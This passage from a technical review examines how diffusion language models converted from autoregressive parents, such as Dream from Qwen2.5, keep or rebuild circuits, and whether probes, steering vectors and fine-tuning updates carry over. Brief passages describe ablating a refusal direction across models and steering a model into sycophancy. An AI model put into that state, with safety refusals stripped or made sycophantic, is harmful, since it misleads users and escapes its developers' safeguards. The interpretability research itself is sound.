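where $z_u$ is the output of $u$, and $\bar g_v$ is the average gradient of the task score with respect to the input of $v$, taken at several points between the two prompts. The gradient tells how much the answer would change if the input of $v$ moved slightly. If the output of $u$ differs by (0.5, −1) between the prompts and the average gradient is (2, 0.5), the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This approximates the effect of swapping that one signal without running the network again for every connection.

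Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 connections with the largest absolute scores in each model. They measured the overlap between the parent and converted models by dividing the number of connections in both sets by the number in either, so an overlap of 0.193 means the models share 324 of their 1,000 connections. They also computed the average layer of each circuit, weighted by the scores. The table gives the number of shared connections, calculated from the published overlaps. It lists the other results with the parent first.

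| Task | Pair | Accuracy, % | Shared connections | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen2.5, Dream | 95.6, 90.2 | 324 | 17.5, 20.4 |
| Names | Llama 2, DiffuLLaMA | 97.2, 87.6 | 162 | 18.2, 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen2.5, Dream | 96.2, 91.8 | 450 | 18.7, 14.4 |
| Later year | Llama 2, DiffuLLaMA | 94.3, 83.2 | 102 | 17.3, 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, Dream | 23.6, 47.7 | 16 | 16.5, 4.8 |
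| Countdown | Llama 2, DiffuLLaMA | 25.3, 32.2 | 62 | 17.1, 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | Qwen2.5, Dream | 63.2, 75.3 | 367 | 13.7, 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | Llama 2, DiffuLLaMA | 64.0, 69.5 | 35 | 13.1, 3.9 |

A network of Dream's shape has roughly 900,000 possible connections, so two random sets of 1,000 would share about one. Even Countdown's 16 shared connections are more than expected by chance, but almost the whole Countdown circuit is new.

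Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps the old circuits where the answer depends only on earlier text, and rebuilds them in earlier layers where it depends on the whole sequence. On the name task, disabling the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of other connections, chosen at random, left it at about 92%.

The evidence that conversion rebuilds circuits is strong for Countdown but weak for the missing-phrase task. In the Qwen pair, the missing-phrase circuits share more connections than the name circuits do, so only the shift in depth suggests a rebuilt circuit. That shift depends on the number of denoising steps. The main result used three steps for Dream and put the average layer at 3.8. When the team repeated the measurement with two steps and with four as a check, the average layer was 10.6 and 10.7. Those results give a drop of three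 layers, which is smaller than the drop for the later-year task, where the circuits are supposed to have survived. The paper doesn't explain why three steps gave such a different result.

The name task is as close as a diffusion model can get to ordinary next-word prediction, because the prompt is complete and the model fills a single mask after it in one step. Because of the offset, Dream makes the prediction from the last visible word, as Qwen2.5 does. A circuit that survives under these conditions could still break down when half of the surrounding words are missing. Kong and colleagues checked one other condition, a different way of corrupting the names, and found an overlap of 0.39, or about 561 shared connections. The count clearly depends on the corruption method, though the circuit stayed in the later layers.

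They also analysed only problems that both models in a pair solve. For Countdown, both models solve 20% of the set, while Dream solves 48%. If conversion gave Dream a new way of solving Countdown problems, the problems that only Dream can solve would be the best place to look for it.

The team tested the early layers' role in Countdown by setting the most important components in layers 2 to 8 of a converted model to zero. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%, while similar damage to random components or to later layers left it at 89.4%. They don't explain why the starting accuracy is so far above the 47.7% and 32.2% in the table. They also don't describe a matching test on the parent model, and early layers may matter in any network, as they did in LLaDA when Zhong and colleagues removed them.

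Even when a connection survives conversion, the components it links may do something different. Kong and colleagues applied the logit lens to single components in the name task. One head in Qwen2.5's last layer pointed strongly to "Dan", and a head in Llama 2 to "Jerry". DiffuLLaMA still had heads that pointed to names, such as "Marian" and "Grace". But in Dream, which shares twice as many connections with its parent as DiffuLLaMA does with its own, the leading components pointed to "Browser" and "Kremlin". The converted models spread the evidence for a name over many components, while their parents relied on a few. The logit lens is an uncertain guide to inner layers, but these results are a reason not to assume that a feature has survived because a connection has.

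Kong and colleagues also had a language model label neurons in the first five layers by the text that activates them. The most common label for DiffuLLaMA was "synonyms for happiness or joy" on both the name task and Countdown. This label has no obvious connection to the arithmetic in Countdown, and the team relies on the labels only for the overall spread of categories.

Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this design does not separate the effects of the diffusion loss from those of the additional training data. A useful control would be to train Qwen2.5 on Dream's 580 billion tokens in the ordinary left-to-right way and see how many of its circuits change.

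### Copying in both directions

Researchers know the induction circuit well from autoregressive models. If a text contains "X A" and later another "X", the circuit predicts "A". It needs two layers. In the earlier layer, a head at "A" records that the previous token was "X". In the later layer, a head at the second "X" finds the position with that record and copies "A" from it.

A model with masks faces a different problem, because the position it has to fill holds only a mask, and every mask has the same embedding. Catruna and Radoi studied how small masked diffusion models solve this, using the same family of models in which they found the mask count. They trained autoregressive and diffusion models with one, two or three attention layers on the same text, then tested them on 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Because the tokens are random, grammar and word frequency can't help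 the models predict them. The induction score is how much higher the log probability of the right token is than in text that doesn't repeat. A score of 4.13 means that the repetition makes the right token about 62 times as probable.

Models with one layer scored near zero. The two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 when the original came before the gap and 4.07 when it came after, so they copy about equally well from text on either side. An autoregressive model can copy only from earlier text.

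The mechanism extends the old one. In the first layer, one head brings the left neighbour's identity to the mask and another brings the right neighbour's. Heads in the second layer use both to find the place in the other copy with the same neighbours, and raise the probability of the token there. Catruna and Radoi made the two neighbours point to different answers by including one source that matched on the left and another that matched on the right. The model gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Disabling the head for the left neighbour shifted the model towards the answer that matched on the right, and disabling the other head did the reverse.

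With only the left neighbours visible, the two-layer diffusion model was worse at copying than its autoregressive counterpart, scoring 2.23 against 3.46. With both sides visible it scored 4.39, about the sum of its two one-sided scores. The copying circuit depends on nearby words and hardly at all on how complete the text is. When the two neighbours on each side stayed visible, the score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as the share of masks increased to 90%. When those neighbours were masked, the score fell to about 0.5.

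Catruna and Radoi trained every model from scratch, so their results don't show what happens to an induction circuit during conversion. Dream fills a gap from the state at its left neighbour, and this offset suggests how the circuit might survive. If the left neighbour is a visible word, the old circuit could still work, because the search can start from the word's own embedding, as it does in Qwen2.5. Conversion would then only have to add a path for the right-hand neighbour and a way to handle a masked left neighbour. LLaDA fills a gap from the mask itself, so it needs both neighbour heads from the start. Running the repeated-token test on Dream and Qwen2.5 would show whether Dream still uses the old heads.

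### Left to right, or from both ends

He and colleagues report that Dream tends to write from left to right even when the sampler allows any order, as one might expect if it kept so much of Qwen2.5. *Lost in Diffusion* instead reports that Dream is more flexible than LLaDA, which writes nearly from left to right.

He and colleagues ran both models without blocks and kept the most confident predictions at each step. They then recorded where each kept token ranked, from left to right, among the positions still masked. In the pens example, the sampler keeps positions 4 and 7 at the third step, when positions 3, 4, 5 and 7 are still masked, so their ranks are second and fourth out of four. A model that wrote strictly from left to right would always keep the tokens with the lowest ranks. Dream mostly kept tokens with low ranks, while LLaDA kept tokens at both ends of the masked stretch.

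The *Lost in Diffusion* experiments also ran without blocks, but used base models to generate up to 1,024 tokens of prose about Wikipedia subjects, with one step per token. At each step, LLaDA kept the prediction with the highest probability, and Dream kept the one with the lowest entropy.

| | He and colleagues | *Lost in Diffusion* |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for LLaDA | Highest confidence | Highest confidence |
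| Rule for Dream | Highest confidence | Lowest entropy |
| Type of text | Competition maths | Answers on factual questions |
| LLaDA's order | Both ends | Mostly left to right |
| Dream's order | Mostly left to right | Not sequential |

The results for LLaDA may not conflict. He and colleagues used LLaDA's instruct version in their main experiments. Without blocks, that version tends to produce too many end-of-text markers, so the late half of the two-sided pattern may be mostly padding. The base version does not do this, which would leave only the preference for early positions. Recounting the ranks without the markers would show whether this explains the difference.

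Dream is harder to explain. Choosing the gap with the lowest entropy can give a different order from choosing the one with the highest confidence. Suppose one gap has two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another has one candidate at 0.65 and the remaining 0.35 spread evenly over 100 words. The confidence rule fills the second gap first, while the entropy rule fills the first, because its entropy is 0.67 and the second's is 2.26. But the two rules mostly agree when the network is nearly certain, so the change of rule alone is unlikely to turn a network that writes left to right into one that writes in a flexible order. Length could also matter, and so could subject, because each line of a maths solution builds on the one before, while many facts in an encyclopaedia-style passage can be written in any order.

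*Lost in Diffusion* argues, partly from indirect evidence, that Dream writes in a flexible order. On long factual answers, Dream's score rose steadily as the number of steps went from 128 to 1,024, while LLaDA's stayed at about 0.27. The paper's explanation is that Dream goes back and forth over the text and LLaDA does not. He and colleagues saw much the same pattern on maths problems, where Dream depended heavily on the number of steps and LLaDA without blocks scored 20.0%, 22.6% and 18.2% with 64, 128 and 256 steps. Yet they found that Dream wrote from left to right. More steps would help a left-to-right model too, because with few steps it has to commit to several neighbouring words at once, before it knows the words they follow, so the gain from extra steps doesn't show which order a model writes in.

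Other evidence supports He and colleagues. Dividing the response into blocks of 128 tokens greatly raised LLaDA's accuracy on MATH-500 but made little difference to Dream's, as one would expect if Dream already worked from left to right. He and colleagues suggest that Dream's long left-to-right training also explains its lower rate of over-denoising. The similarity profiles fit this account as well. However, annotators for *Lost in Diffusion* found context intrusion in 58% of Dream's broken answers and 38% of LLaDA's. In context intrusion, the model commits a stray word far ahead, such as a piece of code, and then fits the rest of the text to it, which Dream could hardly do if it always wrote from left to right.

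Dream most likely has a strong bias toward filling early positions first that some samplers and subjects can override. Anyone studying Dream step by step has to record the order in which each run fills positions, because a signal that seems to grow with denoising progress may only reflect how far along the line the model has written.

### How much of the parent is worth keeping

Ye and colleagues compared base versions of the three models under the same conditions. The figures are percentages. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

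| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B | LLaDA 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.9 | 69.5 | 65.9 |
| HellaSwag | 79.0 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 77.2 | 70.9 |
| Countdown | 6.2 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Sudoku | 21.0 | 81.0 | 46.0 |

Dream beat LLaDA on all of these tests with a quarter as much diffusion training, so the inherited weights helped a lot, though Dream's different data and loss may explain some of its lead. Dream still learned to plan despite starting from those weights. It beat Qwen2.5 on Countdown and Sudoku, as did LLaDA, which inherited no weights. This fits the circuit results, since Dream kept almost none of the old circuit for Countdown.

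Factual recall is worse after conversion. *Lost in Diffusion* reports that Qwen2.5 answered 9.1% of 5,000 questions about details from Wikipedia correctly, while Dream answered 6.0%, a drop of about a third. It is not clear how much of this drop comes from changed weights and how much from the way Dream generates text, since a model could still store a fact but fail to produce it when filling in masks.

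Researchers can control how much a converted model keeps more precisely than with the learning rate, by adding a penalty for moving away from the parent's hidden states:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}+\lambda\sum_{l,j}\lVert h_l^{\,j}-h_{l,\text{parent}}^{\,j}\rVert^2$$

Comparing models trained with different values of λ would show which inherited properties are useful and which are not. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary conversion, while a very large λ would keep the network close to Qwen2.5 and teach it little about filling gaps. The choice of text also matters, because Qwen2.5 has never processed a mask and each of its states depends only on the words to the left. Its states on complete text are a reasonable target, but using its states on a half-masked response would train the converted model to imitate a network that handles masks badly.

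## Whether directions and updates carry over to the converted model

The similarity profiles and circuits suggest that Dream kept part of Qwen2.5's internal organisation, but they don't show whether a probe or steering vector built for Qwen2.5 would work in Dream. Dream would have to represent the same property, such as whether a review is favourable, along the same direction, and a push along that direction would have to change the text in the same way.

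A converted model can meet some of these conditions and not others. Suppose the direction for favourable reviews is (1, 0) in Qwen2.5 and (0.6, 0.8) in Dream. Both models represent the property, and a probe trained on Dream's own states would find it. But the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, so adding 5 units of Qwen2.5's vector moves Dream's state only 3 units along Dream's own direction. If Dream's later layers no longer use that direction, even adding a vector along (0.6, 0.8) would leave the output unchanged.

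Detecting a property and acting on it can require different directions, even within one model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared a direction for detecting hallucination with a direction for making the model refuse, in four autoregressive models. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 to 0.20, an angle of about 80 degrees.

### LLaDA's refusal direction in Llama 3

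Removing LLaDA's refusal direction from Llama 3 had no effect, so Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects representations specific to masked diffusion models.

That conclusion goes too far for two networks with unrelated starting weights. *DiffRetriever* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes starting weights into account when pairing models to compare search methods, and treats Dream and Qwen2.5 as the closer match. Nothing in training gives the 700th entry of a hidden state the same role in two separately trained networks. LLaDA's refusal direction is therefore close to a random direction in Llama 3, and projecting out a random direction changes almost nothing. A refusal direction from another left-to-right model of the same width would probably fail too. Running that control would show whether diffusion has anything to do with the result.

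Features can carry over between separately trained models if a researcher first translates between the models' coordinates. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. It learns one dictionary for two models, with a separate vector in each model for every shared feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction for sycophancy in Llama, picked the shared features closest to it, and mixed Qwen's vectors for those features in the same proportions. Steering Qwen with this mixture made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. Shnaidman and colleagues moved their vector without translation, so they could not have found a refusal feature that both models share but store in different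 coordinates.

### Adding Qwen2.5's fine-tuning to Dream

Dream inherited its weights, so a researcher can move more than a single direction. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, moved whole fine-tuning updates. An update is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning. They added it to the converted model, multiplied by a scale α:

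$$u_A=A_{\text{tuned}}-A_{\text{base}},\qquad D'=D+\alpha\,u_A$$

$A$ is the autoregressive weights and $D$ is the diffusion weights. The sum is well defined because every weight in Qwen2.5 has a counterpart in Dream. But conversion moved those weights about 32 times as far as instruction tuning moved Qwen2.5's (a distance of 729 compared with 23), so the update is added to weights far from those it was learned on.

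It still helped. The table gives scores in percent. IFEval tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can check, and HumanEval+ is a stricter version of HumanEval.

| Model | IFEval | MATH-500 | GSM8K | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream Base | 49.7 | 20.8 | 66.5 | 48.8 |
| Dream Base plus Qwen2.5's update, α = 0.9 | 59.2 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 54.9 |
| Dream Instruct | 63.0 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 51.8 |
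| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 75.3 | 36.6 | 83.0 | 76.8 |

Qin and colleagues chose the scale using only IFEval, so the other columns are a fair check. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to answer in the expected format. In another experiment, Dream Base scored 76.6% on GSM8K without any update, ten points higher than in the table.

They also added the update to Dream Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, and to Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 8B, which NVIDIA converted from Ministral 3. For Nemotron, the update came from a version of Ministral trained to reason at length.

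| Scale of the added update | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream Instruct, IFEval | 63.0 | 67.7 | – | 70.9 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 77.1 | 75.5 |
| Nemotron, MATH-500 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 89.2 | 79.6 | 35.4 | – | – | – |

Each peak score is somewhat inflated because it was chosen as the best of several on the same test. For Dream, the scores on either side of the peak are 74.9 and 75.5, a gain of about 12 points.

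In the diffusion-only control, Qin and colleagues rescaled each diffusion model's own fine-tuning update without adding an autoregressive one. Dream scored at most 63.4, so nearly all of its gain comes from Qwen2.5. Nemotron reached 90.8 with its own update at 0.9 of full strength. Adding the donor's update raised that by 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, which is within the noise.

Nemotron's collapse at 0.8 shows that applying too much of an update can break a converted model. Part of the cause could be a difference in format, since the Ministral and Nemotron vocabularies assign different meanings to 14 token numbers, including the ones Nemotron uses to mark its reasoning. Nemotron is also a weaker test of conversion than Dream, because its developers trained it with both objectives and it can still write from left to right.

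### Where the transfer fails

An update from a parent model does not always carry over to the models converted from it. Dream-Coder and DiffuCoder both come from Qwen2.5-Coder. Adding Qwen2.5-Coder's instruction-tuning update raised Dream-Coder from 57.9% to 67.1% on HumanEval+, but DiffuCoder fell from 61.6% to 60.4% at a scale of 0.1 and to 47.6% at 0.4. Qin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

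Gemma 4 was fine-tuned on questions about radiology images, and the resulting update was applied to DiffusionGemma. This raised DiffusionGemma's score on that test from 57.4% to 74.1%, compared with 71.6% when DiffusionGemma was fine-tuned directly. An update from a second medical dataset raised its score on that dataset from 63.2% to 77.1%, but lowered its score on a third dataset from 43.2% to 37.2%. The fine-tuned Gemma 4 also scored 37.2% on the third dataset, so the update may have transferred a weakness as well as a skill.

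Larger updates failed. The difference between Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5 is about 82 times as long as the instruction-tuning update. Adding 1% of this difference to Dream Base left GSM8K unchanged at 76.6%, adding 5% lowered the score to 74.8%, and adding the full difference lowered the score to zero. Qin and colleagues ran a similar test with code, adding the difference between Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5 to Dream-Coder. That test is hard to interpret because Dream-Coder started from Qwen2.5-Coder and already had this difference, so they were adding it a second time.

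They describe the transfer as one-way because applying the update from Dream's instruction tuning to Qwen2.5 made it worse at maths, lowering its GSM8K score from 62.5% to 56.0%. They suggest that the update may depend on changes Dream acquired during conversion, which Qwen2.5 lacks. But the same update raised Qwen2.5's IFEval score from 40.5% to 46.7%, so some of its effect does transfer from Dream to Qwen2.5.

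### Different weights, similar changes

To find out why the transfer works, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Dream Base on the same 100,000 maths examples and compared the two updates. The cosine similarity between them was 0.009, and 0.016 in a matching experiment on code. Both values are hundreds of times larger than expected for random vectors with billions of entries, but the updates are still nearly perpendicular.

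Two perpendicular weight updates can have the same effect on the inputs that matter. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and one update changes its two weights by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1). The dot product of the updates is zero, but both raise the output by 1 on the input (1, 0).

The team therefore compared what each update does to Dream's hidden states. They collected partly masked texts $m$ from Dream Base's own runs, passed each one through the model with and without an update, and took the difference:

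$$\Delta h_A(m)=h(D+u_A;\,m)-h(D;\,m)$$

They did the same with Dream's own update and measured the cosine similarity between the two differences. It was much higher than the similarity between the weights, and well above that for random updates with the same length, mean and variance.

These states come from the last layer, at the position that predicts the next token. A state there mostly reflects which word the model is about to choose, and both updates came from the same examples, so we would expect both to favour the same words. The comparison shows that the updates push Dream's predictions in similar ways, but not that they use the same features in the middle layers. A random update is also an easy control to beat, and comparing the maths update with the coding update on the same text would be a harder test.

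The transfer itself says more about directions. Consider an update that adds a vector $b$ to a layer's output in proportion to the input's component along $a$:

$$\Delta W=b\,a^\top,\qquad \Delta W\,h=(a\cdot h)\,b$$

Suppose $a$ = (1, 0) marks a request for a list, $b$ = (0, 1) makes a numbered line more likely, and the update adds $b$ to a state in proportion to the state's component along $a$. If conversion had turned every state by 90 degrees, a request for a list would lie along (0, 1), its component along $a$ would be zero, and the update would do nothing. Qwen2.5's instruction-tuning update has a large effect in Dream, so many of the directions it relies on are probably still close to where they were before conversion. This evidence is indirect, since it identifies no particular direction and the update covers every layer at once.

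The useful part of the update also comes from the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and which conversion should have disturbed least. Removing the feed-forward part of the update lowered Dream Base's score on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 30.4%, while removing the attention part left it at 40.8%.

### A direct test that nobody has published

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that moved a probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder from Qwen2.5 to Dream, or from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma. The materials for such a study exist. *DLM-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders for both Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) moved steering vectors between models within the Qwen2.5 family. The design below is an untested proposal based on the methods and pitfalls of the studies above.

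The property should be one that both models acquired before their training diverged, such as sentiment. Refusal is a poor first choice because Qwen2.5 and Dream were instruction-tuned separately, so a difference between their refusal directions might have nothing to do with conversion. Researchers would run the same reviews through both base models and find the direction by the same method in each, because the choice of method can change the result a lot. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe direction and a difference in means from the same model and layer had a cosine of only 0.46.

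Dream, like Qwen2.5, predicts each word from the position before it, so positions in the two models match. DiffusionGemma predicts each canvas word from that word's own position, so canvas position $i$ corresponds to position $i-1$ in Gemma 4. *UNIFUSION* (2026) makes the same shift when it reuses an autoregressive model's next-word prediction for diffusion. Prompt positions need no shift because DiffusionGemma processes the prompt from left to right. According to Google DeepMind, DiffusionGemma's weights can also still generate text from left to right, so researchers could first test a Gemma 4 direction in that mode, without a canvas.

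Researchers would mask 0, 25, 50, 75 and 90% of each review in Dream, and analyse masked and visible positions separately. At 0%, they could run Dream with and without a causal attention mask. The run with the causal mask would isolate the effect of the changed weights, and the run without it would add the effect of attending to later words. At higher rates, less evidence of the review's sentiment is visible, so each score for Qwen2.5's probe would need to be compared with the score of a probe trained on Dream at the same rate.

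**Chance and ceiling.** The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{3584}}\approx 0.017$$

for the 3,584 entries of a Qwen2.5-7B or Dream hidden state. A cosine of 0.05 would therefore be statistically surprising while still meaning that the directions are almost perpendicular. The formula also assumes that all directions are equally likely. If the states varied mainly within 100 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.1. A safer baseline is the cosine between Qwen2.5's sentiment direction and Dream's direction for something unrelated, such as formality. Matching the features of two sparse autoencoders raises the baseline too. If each dictionary held 16,000 features, for example, the best of 16,000 random candidates would reach a cosine of about 0.07.

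The highest cosine one can expect is below 1, because each direction is an estimate from a limited set of prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) re-estimated refusal directions on resampled prompts and got cosines above 0.9 in most cases, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in some layers of Qwen3-8B. If two estimates from separate halves of the data have a cosine of $r_Q$ in Qwen2.5 and $r_D$ in Dream, the measured cosine between the models is roughly

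$$c_{\text{measured}}\approx c_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_Q\,r_D}$$

With $r_Q$ = 0.95 and $r_D$ = 0.80, even identical directions would have a measured similarity of about 0.87. Making the same comparison between Qwen2.5 and its instruct version would show how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a direction.

A probe can fail in the converted model only because all its scores have shifted. Suppose a probe trained on Qwen2.5 scores favourable reviews +2 and hostile ones −2, but in Dream it scores them +5 and +1. With the threshold at zero, it labels every review in Dream favourable, although it still scores the favourable ones higher. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking. Shuffling the labels before training, as Miglani and colleagues did for their correctness probe, gives the score to expect from a probe that has learned nothing about the labels. The equivalent test for a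 sparse autoencoder is to run Qwen2.5's autoencoder on Dream's states and measure how much of their variance it reconstructs.

The steering test would give Dream Qwen2.5's vector, Dream's own vector, a random vector and a vector for an unrelated property, all of the same length. Dream's own vector is essential because if it has no effect either, we can't conclude anything about conversion from the failure of Qwen2.5's vector. Researchers should also try neighbouring layers, since some of Dream's circuits moved.

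The main outcomes would mean different things:

| Cosine | Qwen2.5's probe in Dream | Qwen2.5's vector in Dream | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | Works | Works | The feature stayed in place, and tools for Qwen2.5 can be reused |
| Near the ceiling | Works | Fails, and so does Dream's own | Dream still represents the property, but this direction does not control the text |
| Near chance | Fails | Fails, but Dream's own works | The feature moved, or Dream learned a new one |
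| Near chance | Fails | Works, and random vectors don't | Several directions produce the same behaviour |

If Qwen2.5's probe and a probe trained on Dream both fail on Dream, the property may be gone, or Dream may represent it in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. If Qwen2.5's probe works on complete text but loses accuracy faster than Dream's own probe as more tokens are masked, the direction has carried over only for inputs that resemble Qwen2.5's training data.

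When the cosine is near chance, a fitted map can help show whether a feature is new or has only changed direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's states to the other's, passed a feature's vector through it, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the results were. If Qwen2.5's sentiment vector works in Dream only after such a map is applied, the conversion probably kept the feature but changed its direction. Researchers would have to fit the map on text unrelated to sentiment, because a map fitted on reviews could learn to match sentiment between the two models.

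Comparing converted models that differ in how closely they follow their parent would make the test more informative. According to *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026), earlier conversion methods do nothing explicit to preserve the parent's internal geometry, while its own method anchors the model to the parent's representations throughout training. If Qwen2.5's directions worked better in an anchored model than in one converted the ordinary way from the same weights and text, that would be good evidence that ordinary conversion shifts those directions.
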